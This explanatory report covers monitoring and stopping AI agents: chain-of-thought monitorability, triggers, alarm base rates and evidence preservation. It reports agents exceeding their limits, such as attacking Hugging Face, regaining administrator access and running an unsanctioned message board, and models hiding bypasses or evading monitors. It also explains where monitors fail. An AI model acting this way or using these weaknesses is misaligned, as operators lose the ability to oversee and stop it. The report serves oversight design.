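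Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, describe *identity binding*, which links an agent to a legally responsible person or company. A bank dealing with the agent needn't see that person's or company's name. A trusted intermediary could hold it and release it when needed, much as internet providers do in criminal investigations. An agent's ID could also carry safety certificates, but these can mislead. The paper cites evidence that websites certified by one privacy company were less trustworthy than websites without its certificate.

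Registering agents is fairly easy. *AICID* (2026) describes a working prototype that gives AI contributors to scientific papers a permanent number linked to a model version and a human operator. It is harder to cover people who run their own agents and have no reason to register them. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) avoids registration by using a "canary", distinctive content that an agent takes in and its vendor can later search for. In tests on real agents, simple canaries worked almost perfectly when nobody was trying to evade them, and the paper reports that a more robust kind still worked under attack. But the method depends on a vendor that keeps searchable records, so it wouldn't help with a downloaded model on someone's own computer.

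### Three sources of reasons

The log shows that checker-02 skipped the supplier file but not why. To look for the reason, the company could read the model's chain of thought, ask the model for an explanation afterwards, or measure its internal activity.

The model writes its chain of thought before it acts, so this is the only one of the three that a person can simply read in time to prevent the payment. It might show whether checker-02 missed the new account number or noticed it and ignored it. But the text may be unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't reflect how the model reached its decision. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways this happens, each with its own test:

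- **Rationalisation.** The model has already settled on an answer and writes a plausible argument for it. Testers add a hint that changes the answer and check whether the reasoning mentions it.
- **Scaffolding.** The model needs to produce the text to reach its answer, but the words don't describe the calculation. Testers change or remove parts of the text and see whether performance falls as expected.
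- **Hidden content.** The choice or order of words carries information that a reader can't see. Testers reword the text without changing its meaning and see whether performance falls.

An explanation requested afterwards is easier to read, and the investigator can ask follow-up questions. But the model generates it anew from the stored conversation, and it may be only a plausible story. It is best used as a prediction to test. If checker-02's explanation is that it skips the file for invoices under €50,000, the company can give a larger invoice to a copy of the agent that has no credentials and see whether the copy opens the file. Davies and Bearman cite an evaluation of 18 leading models by Mayne and colleagues, who argue that models' explanations help predict their behaviour.

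Internal measurements use a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes between taking in text and producing it. Researchers can train a small program, called a probe, to recognise patterns in these numbers that accompany, for example, deception. A probe may detect something the model never writes down, but it may instead have learned to recognise a topic or style common in its training examples. An honest discussion of fraud could then trigger it. Even a correct detection doesn't explain what the agent was trying to do.

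A company that rents its model usually can't measure activations and may not get the full chain of thought. Ansari found that Anthropic could return the raw reasoning text to customers, while OpenAI supplied only summaries. Google displayed the full text in its own console but sent programs only a signed code. A company should check how much of the reasoning a provider returns before choosing a model, because it can store only what it receives.

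### The case for monitoring the chain of thought

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, argued for monitoring models' reasoning, which they called a "new and fragile opportunity". *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) summarises their argument. Current models reason in ordinary language, so a monitor can look for an intention to misbehave. On sufficiently hard tasks, a model can't reach the answer without writing out its reasoning, so the reasoning should be difficult to hide.

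Developers could unintentionally lose the ability to monitor a model's chain of thought, for example by changing how they reward models in training or by adopting designs that do more of the reasoning internally. Such monitoring is still very valuable. Davies and Bearman note that, according to OpenAI, its chain-of-thought monitor would probably have caught the agents that attacked Hugging Face if it had been running.

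By September 2026 there was clear evidence that newer models were becoming harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) of GPT-6 Astra reported that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. Google DeepMind also found its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, harder to monitor than earlier ones, although the company described the model's reasoning as still legible and informative.

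OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which Astra carries out a task and a second model, acting as a monitor, answers a question about what Astra did, such as whether a hint influenced its answer. The monitor sees only the chain of thought, only the actions, or both. Its score is the share of cases it detects when the behavior occurred, multiplied by the share it clears when the behavior didn't occur. A monitor that detects 80% and clears 90% scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, while one that flags everything scores 0.

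Monitors that read only the chain of thought did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of reasoning, mainly because Astra wrote less, and sometimes nothing. In several tests, the gap largely closed when the two models wrote equally long chains, but in others it remained. In one of these, a hint changed Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave a justification that appeared independent of the hint. In some coding tests, Astra described a way around a constraint as ordinary code organisation, while Sol was more explicit that it was bypassing the constraint.

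Monitors that saw only actions did better on Astra than on Sol, but OpenAI attributes part of that gain to quirks in the tests. For both models, monitors that could read the reasoning still did substantially better than those limited to actions. When OpenAI instructed Astra to avoid detection, Astra sometimes succeeded, mainly against monitors that saw only its reasoning. A monitor should therefore have access to both an agent's actions and its reasoning.

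OpenAI also measured how well models can control what they write while reasoning. It paired questions with instructions about the chain of thought, such as using only lowercase letters. A low score is better, since a model that can't control the style of its reasoning probably can't disguise it. Among chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens (pieces of words), Astra followed the instruction in 60.9%, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the earlier GPT-5.5 Thinking. Astra showed much more of the control that disguising its reasoning would require, but the test doesn't show that it does so in ordinary use.

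### Why monitorability is falling

During reinforcement learning, automated graders give the model its rewards. If the graders could see the chain of thought, the model might learn to write innocent-looking reasoning without behaving any better. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, a critical commentary on the system card, reports that OpenAI says it put no direct pressure of this kind on Astra's reasoning and attributes the decline to greater capability.

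Hiding the reasoning from graders is sensible but may not be enough. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists other possible causes of reduced monitorability, including reasoning that accidentally leaks into the graded material. The same model also writes the reasoning and the answer, so rewarding one may change the other.

The commentary argues that the decline is too large for greater capability alone to explain. Its best evidence is a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, which estimated that Astra, with no chain of thought, can solve maths problems that take humans about 30 minutes. Astra's general ability would suggest 5 to 9 minutes, according to the commentary. The institute had little time for the test and cautioned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training. If the estimate is roughly right, Astra can now do many more tasks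 without writing anything down.

Astra's design is another suspected cause. It reportedly uses a "looped" architecture, which runs text through some of the same layers repeatedly, allowing more computation before each word. OpenAI believes this has had little effect so far. Several experts told Fortune they worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all.

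According to Davies and Bearman, Anthropic found only a slight increase in control over reasoning in Claude Mythos 5.1, and Google found none in Gemini 4 Argon after accounting for length. These results are some evidence that more capable models don't have to change as much as Astra did. They don't settle the question, because the developers use different tests and none of the three developers reports all five of the measures that Davies and Bearman recommend: outside access to the reasoning, its readability, its faithfulness, the monitor's detection rate, and how much seeing the reasoning adds to seeing the actions alone.

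The choice of measure also matters. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) gives a model a hint and compares how often the monitor notices its influence with how often the hint actually mattered:

**monitorability score = share of successes flagged ÷ share of successes due to the hint** (capped at 1)

If the hint raises a model's success rate from 40% to 80%, half of its successes are due to the hint. If the monitor flags the hint's influence in 30% of the successes, the score is 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6. A monitor that flags every run would get a perfect score, so this measure needs a separate check for false alarms. OpenAI's measure has that check built in.

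*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) raises a more basic challenge. It found cases in which models needed their chain of thought to do a task, yet the text didn't reveal what had influenced them. This weakens the 2025 argument that necessary reasoning will be visible. The experiments covered only harmless behaviour and models with at most 31 billion parameters, so the result may not apply to larger models or dangerous plans.

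For a company running agents, the chain of thought is still worth storing and reading. Evidence of trouble in it can justify stopping the agent, but an innocent-looking or empty chain of thought is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

### Messages that people cannot read

Agents' messages to one another can be hard to review because there are so many. Perez recounts that in OpenAI's July test, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on their unsanctioned board. A person who spent ten seconds on each would need over 190 hours to read them all. Another model can search them faster, but then the company depends on that model's judgement.

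The language agents use can also drift until people struggle to read it. When OpenAI published examples of sub-agents' reasoning from a later case of misbehaviour, it added "plain-language interpretations", presumably because readers couldn't follow the originals. Messages between agents could become just as hard to follow, since agents that share abbreviations have little need for full sentences. A translation may contain errors, so the record should keep the original beside it.

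Messages between agents can read normally and still carry a hidden meaning. The rewording test for chains of thought should work on these messages too. A company could have the harness paraphrase a sample of them before delivery, then check whether the agents still work together as well. The test wouldn't help if agents exchanged activations instead of words, because there would be no text to reword. A company that wants a readable record should not allow agents to communicate that way.

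For routine work, the best solution is probably to replace free text with a form. Checker-02 would send payer-04 the invoice number, its decision and a list of the files it had checked. Payer-04's harness would refuse any payment if the supplier file wasn't on the list. Checker-02's harness should fill in the list from its own log, because the model might name a file it never opened.

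## Deciding when to stop

In the payments company, a clerk happened to notice a forged invoice. A company can't rely on chance discoveries, so it has to decide in advance which signals should lead it to stop an agent. These signals, called *triggers*, come from fixed limits, statistical alarms, AI monitors or reports from people.

### What each trigger can detect

A *fixed limit* is a rule that the harness enforces without judging what the agent is trying to do. Examples are a maximum payment of €50,000, no more than 20 payments an hour, and no transfers to certain countries. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends ceilings on the number of sub-agents, the rate of their calls and the resources they use. Limits work instantly, and nothing the model writes can change them. But the €50,000 maximum would not have stopped the forged invoice, which was for €40,000. A limit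 of €30,000 would have stopped it, but would also have blocked every genuine invoice above that amount.

A *statistical alarm* compares an agent's behaviour with records of earlier runs. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) tested one that predicted when coding agents would fail from how often they looped. With a strict threshold, the alarm raised no false alarms but caught only 11.3% of failures. With a looser threshold, it caught 85.2%, and 86.4% of its alarms were correct. The paper suggests using the strict threshold for automatic resets and the looser one for alerting a person. However, its figures imply that about 84% of all runs failed, so an alarm that went off at random would have been correct nearly as often as the looser one.

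An *AI monitor* is a second model that judges what the agent does, so it can catch problems that no rule covers. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor for the company's coding agent. The monitor receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's own explanations, which might persuade it to allow something dangerous. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor had identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to.

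Monitors that read an agent's reasoning also depend on how much that reasoning reveals about the agent's behavior. This monitorability has fallen in some new models. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) adds that a monitor that is itself an agent has the same weaknesses as the agents it supervises.

People can notice problems that no software records, such as when a supplier phones to say it wasn't paid, but their reports often come late. OpenAI ran an AI monitor on its internal coding agents for five months, and according to IT Brief UK, the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported and some they hadn't. This suggests that a company shouldn't rely mainly on people's reports to decide when to stop an agent, although the comparison can't reveal problems that both the monitor and the employees missed.

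### Gradual drift and harm spread over many agents

Some runs go wrong even though no single action looks dangerous. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) gives the example of an agent asked to summarise customer feedback and share it with the team. The agent reads customer records, saves them to a working file and emails the file through an outside service. A check on each step would probably approve it, but together the steps leak personal data.

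Drift can occur even after a refusal. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) found that several models first refused a malicious request in words and later began work on it anyway. The paper attributes this to the fact that nothing in the system treated the refusal as final. A harness could therefore end the task whenever the model refuses. This would sometimes end a harmless task, but it takes little effort and uses a signal the company already has.

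Harm can also be spread over many agents. Suppose 25 agents may each pay up to €10,000, and each sends €9,000 to the same new account. The company loses €225,000 although no agent has broken its limit. A limit on the total that any new account can receive would have stopped the second payment. Whether a trigger catches drift or combined harm therefore depends largely on what records it draws on:

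| Trigger | Gradual drift | Harm spread over many agents |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit | Only if a running total crosses it | Only if the agents share one total |
| Statistical alarm | If earlier runs drifted in a similar way | Only if it pools the agents' records |
| AI monitor | If it reviews the whole run | Only if it receives several agents' records |
| Human report | Usually after the harm is visible | Sometimes, because a victim may notice the combined effect |

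Developers have started to review whole runs. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, built for long tasks, that failed in ways earlier tests had not caught. OpenAI paused internal access and, among other changes, added a monitor that follows the entire run. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who can resume the session if the alarm is false. Pooling the records of many agents is harder because, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* notes, their reasoning is spread over many handoffs.

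### Predicting a violation

SafetyDrift tries to raise the alarm before a drifting agent does harm. It works as follows:

1. After each action, the monitor updates three facts about the run: the most sensitive data the agent has reached (five levels), the most powerful kind of tool it has used (four levels), and whether its effects can be undone (three levels).
2. Twelve rules sort the 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 combinations into five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical and violated. An agent that has read sensitive data and then sends something irreversible over the network counts as "violated", and a run can never leave that level.
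3. Records of earlier runs show how often agents at each level moved to each other level in one step. The model assumes that the next level depends only on the current one, which makes it a *Markov chain*.
4. From these rates the monitor works out the chance of a violation within a set number of steps. If the chance exceeds a threshold, the monitor intervenes.

For example, an agent at the mild level has a 13% chance of a violation at the next step, a 74% chance of staying where it is and a 13% chance of moving to elevated, where the chance of a violation per step is 7%. The chance of a violation within two steps is therefore:

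0.13 + 0.74 × 0.13 + 0.13 × 0.07 ≈ 0.24

Within five steps it is about 46%. These figures are averages over all tasks, and the monitor uses separate rates for each of four task types.

Dhodapkar and Pishori collected 357 runs of agents on 40 simulated tasks, fitted the model on 285 of them and tested it on the other 72. The monitor caught 36 of the 38 violations (94.7%), on average 3.7 steps in advance, and wrongly flagged 4 of the 34 safe runs (11.8%). A language model that judged each step separately caught 52.6% of the violations and wrongly flagged 38.2% of the safe runs. When the researchers also gave it the three most recent actions, it caught slightly more violations but wrongly flagged 47.1% of the safe runs.

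These results look much less impressive when broken down by type of task. All 100 communication runs and 80 of the 100 data-handling runs ended in a violation, compared with 6 of the other 157 runs. A rule that flagged every communication and data-handling task, without observing the agent, would have caught 180 of the 186 violations (96.8%) and wrongly flagged 20 of the 171 safe runs (11.7%), which is about as well as the monitor did. The study is good evidence that some kinds of work need closer supervision, but it does little to show that the monitor can tell a run that ends in a violation from a safe run of the same kind.

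The monitor also can't read what an agent sends, so Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that some "violations" may be emails where the agent had properly removed the personal data.

At one action every 2 seconds, as in the earlier illustration of 25 agents, a warning of 3.7 steps gives about 7 seconds. That is enough time for the harness to pause the agent, but not for a person to read the record and decide.

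### Base-rate example: why most alarms can be false

The numbers in this example are invented. A company runs 1,000,000 agent sessions, of which 10 are dangerous. Its monitor catches 95% of the dangerous sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest:

| | Dangerous | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 10 | 999,990 |
| Alarms | 9.5 | about 1,000 |

The chance that a flagged session is dangerous is 9.5 ÷ (9.5 + 1,000), or about 0.94%. The monitor makes few mistakes, but more than 99% of its alarms are false because harmless sessions far outnumber dangerous ones.

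When dangerous sessions are rare, false alarms can far outnumber true ones, which a test with many dangerous runs doesn't show. In the SafetyDrift test, 36 of 40 alarms were correct, but more than half of the runs contained a violation. At the same error rates, a million sessions with only 10 dangerous ones would produce about 118,000 false alarms and 9 or 10 true ones.

Serious cases seem to be rare in practice. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI's monitor covered tens of millions of internal coding runs. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them deliberate tests by staff, and no real conversation reached the highest level.

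A second check on the flagged sessions helps a great deal if it makes different mistakes. A second monitor that is as accurate as the first, with independent errors, would confirm about 9 of the true alarms and only 1 of the false ones, so a session that both flag would have a 90% chance of being dangerous. If the second monitor instead repeated half of the first one's false alarms, about 500 would remain, and the chance would be less than 2%. Two copies of the same model are likely to share many mistakes, so the second check should use different evidence, such as the bank's records.

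### When an alarm justifies a stop

Whether to act on an alarm depends on what each mistake would cost. Let *p* be the probability that the session is dangerous, *C* the cost of a false stop and *H* the harm from a missed danger. The average costs are:

- **Stopping:** (1 − *p*) × *C*
- **Continuing:** *p* × *H*

Stopping is cheaper when *pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*. Rearranging this gives the rule:

**stop when *p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *H*)**

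If a false stop of the whole system does 1 unit of harm and a missed danger does 99, the threshold for stopping is 1 ÷ (1 + 99) = 1%. The alarm in the example gives a 0.94% probability of danger, so it doesn't justify a full stop by itself. But if 11 of the million sessions were dangerous instead of 10, the probability would be 1.03%, and the company should stop everything.

Pausing only the flagged session is much less disruptive. If the loss from an unnecessary pause is 0.05, the threshold falls to 0.05 ÷ 99.05, or about 0.05%. The probability that the alarm is correct is well above that, so the company should pause the session and investigate.

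The rule assumes that a stop prevents all the harm. If a stop prevents only half, *H* has to be halved, and the threshold for a full stop rises to about 2%. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026) describes a similar problem with restarts. A monitor may correctly predict that an agent will fail, but if a fresh attempt would probably fail too, restarting only wastes the remaining time and the original agent's chance of success.

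The rule also assumes that the company knows how common dangerous sessions are and that its monitor works as well in use as in tests. Nobody has reliable figures for either, and an agent trying to avoid detection would make the test results too optimistic. The rule compares average losses, so a company facing a catastrophe it couldn't recover from might reasonably stop the agent at a lower probability. It leaves out the option of waiting a few seconds for more evidence.

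The losses in the formula have to include harm to other people. A company that counts only its own losses will set *H* too low, because a false stop interrupts its own business while a leak mostly hurts its customers. It will then stop the agent too rarely, even if it applies the formula correctly.

An accurate alarm isn't always worth acting on. *RESCUE* (2026) tested monitors on robots controlled by AI models and found no good evidence that any of them cost less than never intervening, under its main test conditions with capable robots. When the researchers chose thresholds to minimise cost, five of eight arrangements raised no alarms in the final test. Replacing an immediate stop and reset with a scripted recovery reduced the excess cost by a factor of 3.1 to 13.4, but didn't make the monitors worthwhile overall. The failures in these tests were failed tasks, and the result could be quite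 different where a missed alarm causes serious harm.

### Why people don't use an available stop

Sending every alarm to a person may not be reliable, because people tend to trust a machine even when it is wrong (*automation bias*). Perez also notes that people's attention fades when they watch a process that rarely requires intervention.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which 1,053 paid testers worked with the company's coding agent, which asked for approval before running commands. In each session, Anthropic replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands, while Anthropic's monitor blocked 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The monitor allowed only 6 of the commands that testers blocked, so adding the testers' decisions to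 the monitor's would have made almost no difference.

Anthropic was arguing for fewer approval requests, and its testers may have been less careful than usual because they weren't protecting their own work. But real users also approve 97% of such requests, while they reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. People are probably more useful making a few large decisions than hundreds of small ones. Anthropic still recommends that a person review high-stakes changes to live systems.

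People may fail to act even when the danger is plain. Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* reports that about 12 people walked past the man trapped on the Boston-area escalator and that the first emergency call came after roughly 18 minutes. The transit authority then ran a campaign telling riders to use the stop buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July 2026, someone stopped it within about two minutes, according to Perez. The campaign may have helped, but the circumstances were also different, as WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* says the person directly ahead of the rider pressed the button.

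Training doesn't solve the problem either. Airlines require pilots to abandon a landing and climb away (a *go-around*) if the approach is unstable, for example because the aircraft is too fast. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017), about 4% of approaches are unstable, and only around 3% of those end in a go-around.

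Blajev and Curtis (2017), in *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, found that ignoring the go-around rule had become normal, that managers paid little attention and that pilots considered the criteria unrealistic. The pilots' view had some basis, since flight crews reported that one go-around in ten had a potentially hazardous outcome, and the existing guidance may have required go-arounds for some approaches with very little risk. Blajev and Curtis conclude that pilots should go around only when continuing is riskier, which is the same reasoning as the stopping rule. A company that requires a full stop for too many alarms should expect its staff to start ignoring alarms, including those that warrant a stop.

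They also suggest that automated alerts could be the single most effective way to improve pilots' decisions. Perez describes process plants that go further, with systems that shut the plant down automatically when a measurement such as pressure crosses a threshold. This works well because engineers can measure pressure and know what level is dangerous. A company can similarly count an agent's payments, but it has no equally reliable measure of whether the agent is acting against its instructions.

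For many alarms, a sensible compromise is to pause the agent automatically and then call a person, who can decide whether to resume it with the benefit of more time and a fuller record. If nobody responds, the agent stays paused.

### Graded responses

A company doesn't need to choose between ignoring an alarm and stopping everything. It can start with a mild response and move to a stronger one as the evidence grows:

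| Evidence | Response |
|---|---|
| One suspicious action | Block the action and let the agent try another way |
| Repeated blocks or a suspicious run | Pause the session and call a person |
| Confirmation from a separate source, or similar alarms in several sessions | Stop all the agents that might be affected |
| Serious harm already under way | Stop at once and revoke credentials |

When the monitor in Anthropic's coding agent blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer method. After 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the harness stops the agent and asks the user. If no user is present, the harness ends the process.

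Without the milder first step, the monitor would be almost unusable for long tasks. If it wrongly blocks 0.4% of actions and its errors are independent, ending the session at the first block would needlessly interrupt about 55% of harmless sessions with 200 checked actions.

But graded responses also give a dangerous agent more chances to get an action past the monitor. Suppose an agent repeatedly attempts dangerous actions and the monitor has a 17% chance of missing each one. The chance that a dangerous action gets through is 17% if the first block ends the session, but 1 − 0.83³, or about 43%, if the session ends only after three blocks in a row. The higher risk may be acceptable when an agent is editing files that the user can restore, but not when a single action could publish medical records.

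Waiting for a person is also risky when many agents are involved. The 25 agents in the earlier illustration could take 1,500 actions in the two minutes someone spent reading the alarm. For fast or irreversible harm, the company should skip the milder steps and accept more false stops.

The harness can also delay dangerous actions. If it held every first payment to a new account for an hour, the supplier would hardly notice, and the clerk would have time to look at the forged invoice before the bank received the instruction.

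## Where fast shutdown and transparency conflict

A fast stop and a good decision record usually help each other. If the record shows that checker-02 approved the forged invoice without opening the supplier file, the operator of a 25-agent system can stop that agent and leave the other 24 running. Without the record, the operator has to guess which agent to stop or stop them all. Lu (2026) makes the same point in *Safe AI Evaluation* about tests of AI agents, where a shutdown may also interrupt unrelated tasks if the records of delegated work are incomplete. OpenAI's technical report on the attack on Hugging Face describes tools the company is developing to halt tests by workload, agent type or task type. These tools can only be as precise as the records linking each running program to those categories.

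Being unable to monitor an agent can also be a reason to stop it. In October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and two security agencies published voluntary practices for companies that train and test highly capable agents. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the practices call for shutdown policies that cover monitor failures and tampering.

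An operator may have to stop an agent before understanding what it is doing, and stopping it can make that harder to find out later.

### Waiting for an explanation

While an operator investigates what caused an alarm, the agents can keep acting. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI decided that staff should pause the activity if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alarm is false. In that time, 25 agents that each act every 2 seconds would take 22,500 actions (25 × 0.5 × 1,800). OpenAI also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity coming to light, so the agents could run for an hour and take 45,000 actions even if staff are notified and respond on time. For the most severe alarms, staff get a call at any hour and can end the experiment immediately.

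Whether it is worth waiting depends on how quickly harm builds up, which the earlier stopping rule leaves out. Let *p* and *C* again be the probability of danger and the cost of a false stop, and let *h* be the harm that dangerous agents do per minute. If an explanation arrives after *T* minutes and settles the question, waiting for it costs *p* × *h* × *T* on average, so it is better than stopping at once only if:

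***T* < (1 − *p*)*C* ÷ (*ph*)**

In this invented example, dangerous agents would steal €100 a minute. Stopping harmless agents completely costs €500, and pausing them costs €20.

| Probability of danger | Longest worthwhile wait before a full stop | Longest worthwhile wait before a pause |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 8 hours | About 20 minutes |
| 10% | 45 minutes | Under 2 minutes |
| 50% | 5 minutes | 12 seconds |

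It is usually best to make sure that pausing causes little disruption, pause early, and look for the explanation afterwards. Holding risky payments for an hour also helps, because it brings *h* close to zero while the clerk investigates.

The formula assumes that the explanation is right, but it may be wrong. On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's staff correctly traced a security alert to a test whose agents were misusing an internal service. The on-call team advised that the test didn't need to stop, but identifying the source of the activity didn't establish that it was harmless. On 5 July, responders found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of the service.

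The cause may also be impossible to establish quickly. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, an event counts as a "control incident" under the October practices only if neither the operator nor an attacker instructed the agent to do it. A company may not know this at first, so it shouldn't make stopping the agent depend on the classification. Participants at a NIST workshop warned that some failures will happen too fast for a person to pause the agent in time, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Axios reports that OpenAI's eventual goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

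### Preserving the evidence

Pausing also protects evidence that may disappear if the operator ends an agent's process immediately. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) sorts this evidence into five kinds: the agent's reasoning, identity and settings, memory, communications, and actions. A single session transcript can contain the reasoning, messages and tool calls, and most of it will survive if the harness sends it to another machine during the session. The operator may still lose anything that was only in working memory, such as a reply the harness hadn't yet saved or the state of a program the agent had launched.

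| Method | What it preserves | How much it delays the stop | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend the process | Working memory, as it was | Hardly at all | Credentials stay valid, and a power failure loses everything |
| Copy, then end the process | Working memory and files | Seconds or minutes, unless the process is already suspended | The copy contains passwords and private data |
| Log continuously to another machine | Whatever the harness sent before the stop | Not at all | It misses anything nobody chose to log |

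Copying a machine's memory takes too long if the agents are still running. A machine with 64 GB of memory that copies 2 GB a second needs 32 seconds, in which 25 agents could take 400 actions. The operator should therefore suspend the agents, block their credentials, copy the memory and only then end the processes. Continuous logging provides a record when an emergency leaves no time for these steps. It is especially useful before a power cut, which Perez notes can destroy or corrupt the logs on the machines that lose power.

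Running the agent again is a poor substitute for the original evidence. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) points out that a model may behave differently the second time, and that its provider may have changed or retired it by then. The agent's memory and the documents it consults also change, so someone has to copy them and record when. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants at the NIST workshop also said incidents are hard to reproduce.

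For this reason, investigators may need the model itself. The October practices recommend preserving its weights and the environment it ran in, as far as an investigation requires. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, is the only US proposal Perez found that would make companies preserve weights and monitoring data when the government orders a stop.

Preserved evidence can also show that a stop needs to go further. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files they had preserved from an outside account that the agents had used. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after its own break-in, which suggested that the two companies were investigating the same incident. If OpenAI had deleted the files, it might have taken longer to learn that its agents had attacked another company.

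But keeping evidence can also be risky. In another of OpenAI's tests, agents regained administrator access using material that earlier agents had left in storage the later ones could read. Investigators should therefore keep their copies of evidence where no agent can reach them. OpenAI moved the saved versions of the model most responsible for the attack into restricted storage.

Outsiders may also have a claim to the evidence. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena and that other states asked it to preserve internal documents. Those documents may show why staff didn't order a stop, which the agents' logs can't show.

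None of these methods can recover reasoning that the model never wrote down or that its provider never returned. Investigators also need tools that can analyse what they have saved. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* (2026) reports that AI safety guardrails hindered Hugging Face's investigation of the intrusion. OpenAI had loosened the same kind of guardrails for its test.

Some evidence, such as whether an agent would recruit other agents, can be collected only if the agent keeps running. To collect it, Lu would let evaluators watch a failure continue, but only inside a contained test environment. They would have to stop it if it threatened real systems, exceeded agreed limits or became too hard to monitor. A company whose agents handle real money should stop them when they fail, even though it loses this evidence.

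### Training on what the reasoning reveals

If a developer penalises reasoning that reveals misbehaviour, the model may learn to hide the reasoning instead of behaving better. The monitor then loses evidence it would have used to trigger a stop.

The usual answer is to train on the model's actions and use its reasoning only to raise alarms. OpenAI's plans after the Hugging Face attack include monitoring models' reasoning more widely and using reward models more to discourage unsafe behaviour in training. These measures are compatible as long as the reward models don't score the reasoning.

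But *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning can become less revealing even when training puts no pressure on it. The paper proposes rewarding *mutual information*, which measures how much the reasoning reduces a reader's uncertainty about the model's output.

Suppose an agent approves half of all invoices. Before reading its reasoning, an observer has 1 bit of uncertainty about each decision, the amount that one yes-or-no answer resolves. If the reasoning always reveals the decision, the mutual information is 1 bit. If it lets the observer predict each decision with 90% accuracy, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain and the mutual information is about 0.53 bits. If the reasoning reads the same whatever the agent decides, the mutual information is 0.

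In several test environments, this reward kept the reasoning from becoming obscure even when the researchers also trained the model against a monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) uses a related method that focuses on cases where the reasoning reveals least. The method restored useful evidence to reasoning that had become compressed or evasive, without requiring labels of the models' behaviour.

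These results are encouraging, but reasoning can predict an action without revealing the motive. "The supplier is approved, so I'll pay" correctly predicts a payment even if the model recognised the forgery and didn't mention it. *Monitorability Is Trainable* also leaves open whether the improvement lasts through further training or pressure to evade a monitor. Developers should probably keep at least one monitor whose results never affect training. This protection still weakens over time if they discard every model the monitor flags and release the first that passes, because doing so selects for models the monitor can't catch.

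A similar problem arises while an agent is running. Lu recommends that monitors in tests send their findings only to people, because an agent that learns it is being watched may change its behaviour. But the agent then can't use the findings to correct itself. Anthropic's coding tool does give the agent its reason for blocking an action, but this would also help an evasive agent learn what the monitor detects.

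### Publishing the conditions for a stop

The case for publishing stop conditions is strong. Perez points out that a developer usually knows most about its system's dangers but also has legal, financial and reputational reasons to keep it running. If the developer keeps its stop conditions secret, outsiders can't tell whether they are too lenient or whether the developer ignored them. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to describe in advance when they would shut a model down.

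However, a forger who knows that a company holds payments above €30,000 will send an invoice for €29,000. Agents might also learn published conditions, since developers train models on public text and many agents can search the web. Keeping the conditions secret may only work for a while, because someone who sends enough invoices can work out which ones the company holds.

A reasonable compromise is to publish general criteria and disclose exact thresholds only to auditors and regulators:

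| | Public | Auditors and regulators only |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for a stop | Types of event, such as suspected fraud or a data leak | Exact amounts, alarm scores and detection rules |
| Decision | Who makes it and how soon | The evidence in each case |
| Past performance | Numbers of stops, false alarms and missed incidents | Weaknesses that the company hasn't fixed |

OpenAI's 30-minute rule is a public criterion of this kind. Outsiders could later check whether staff followed it, and it doesn't reveal what sets off an alarm. But an attacker can also learn from it that an unresolved alarm may leave half an hour to act. Anthropic's figures for its own monitor are safer to publish. According to Axios, in ten trials of 40 simulated attacks, the monitor missed the same 20 attacks every time and caught only 8 every time. Customers can use these numbers to judge how far to rely on the monitor,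 but an attacker couldn't learn from the numbers alone which methods would work.

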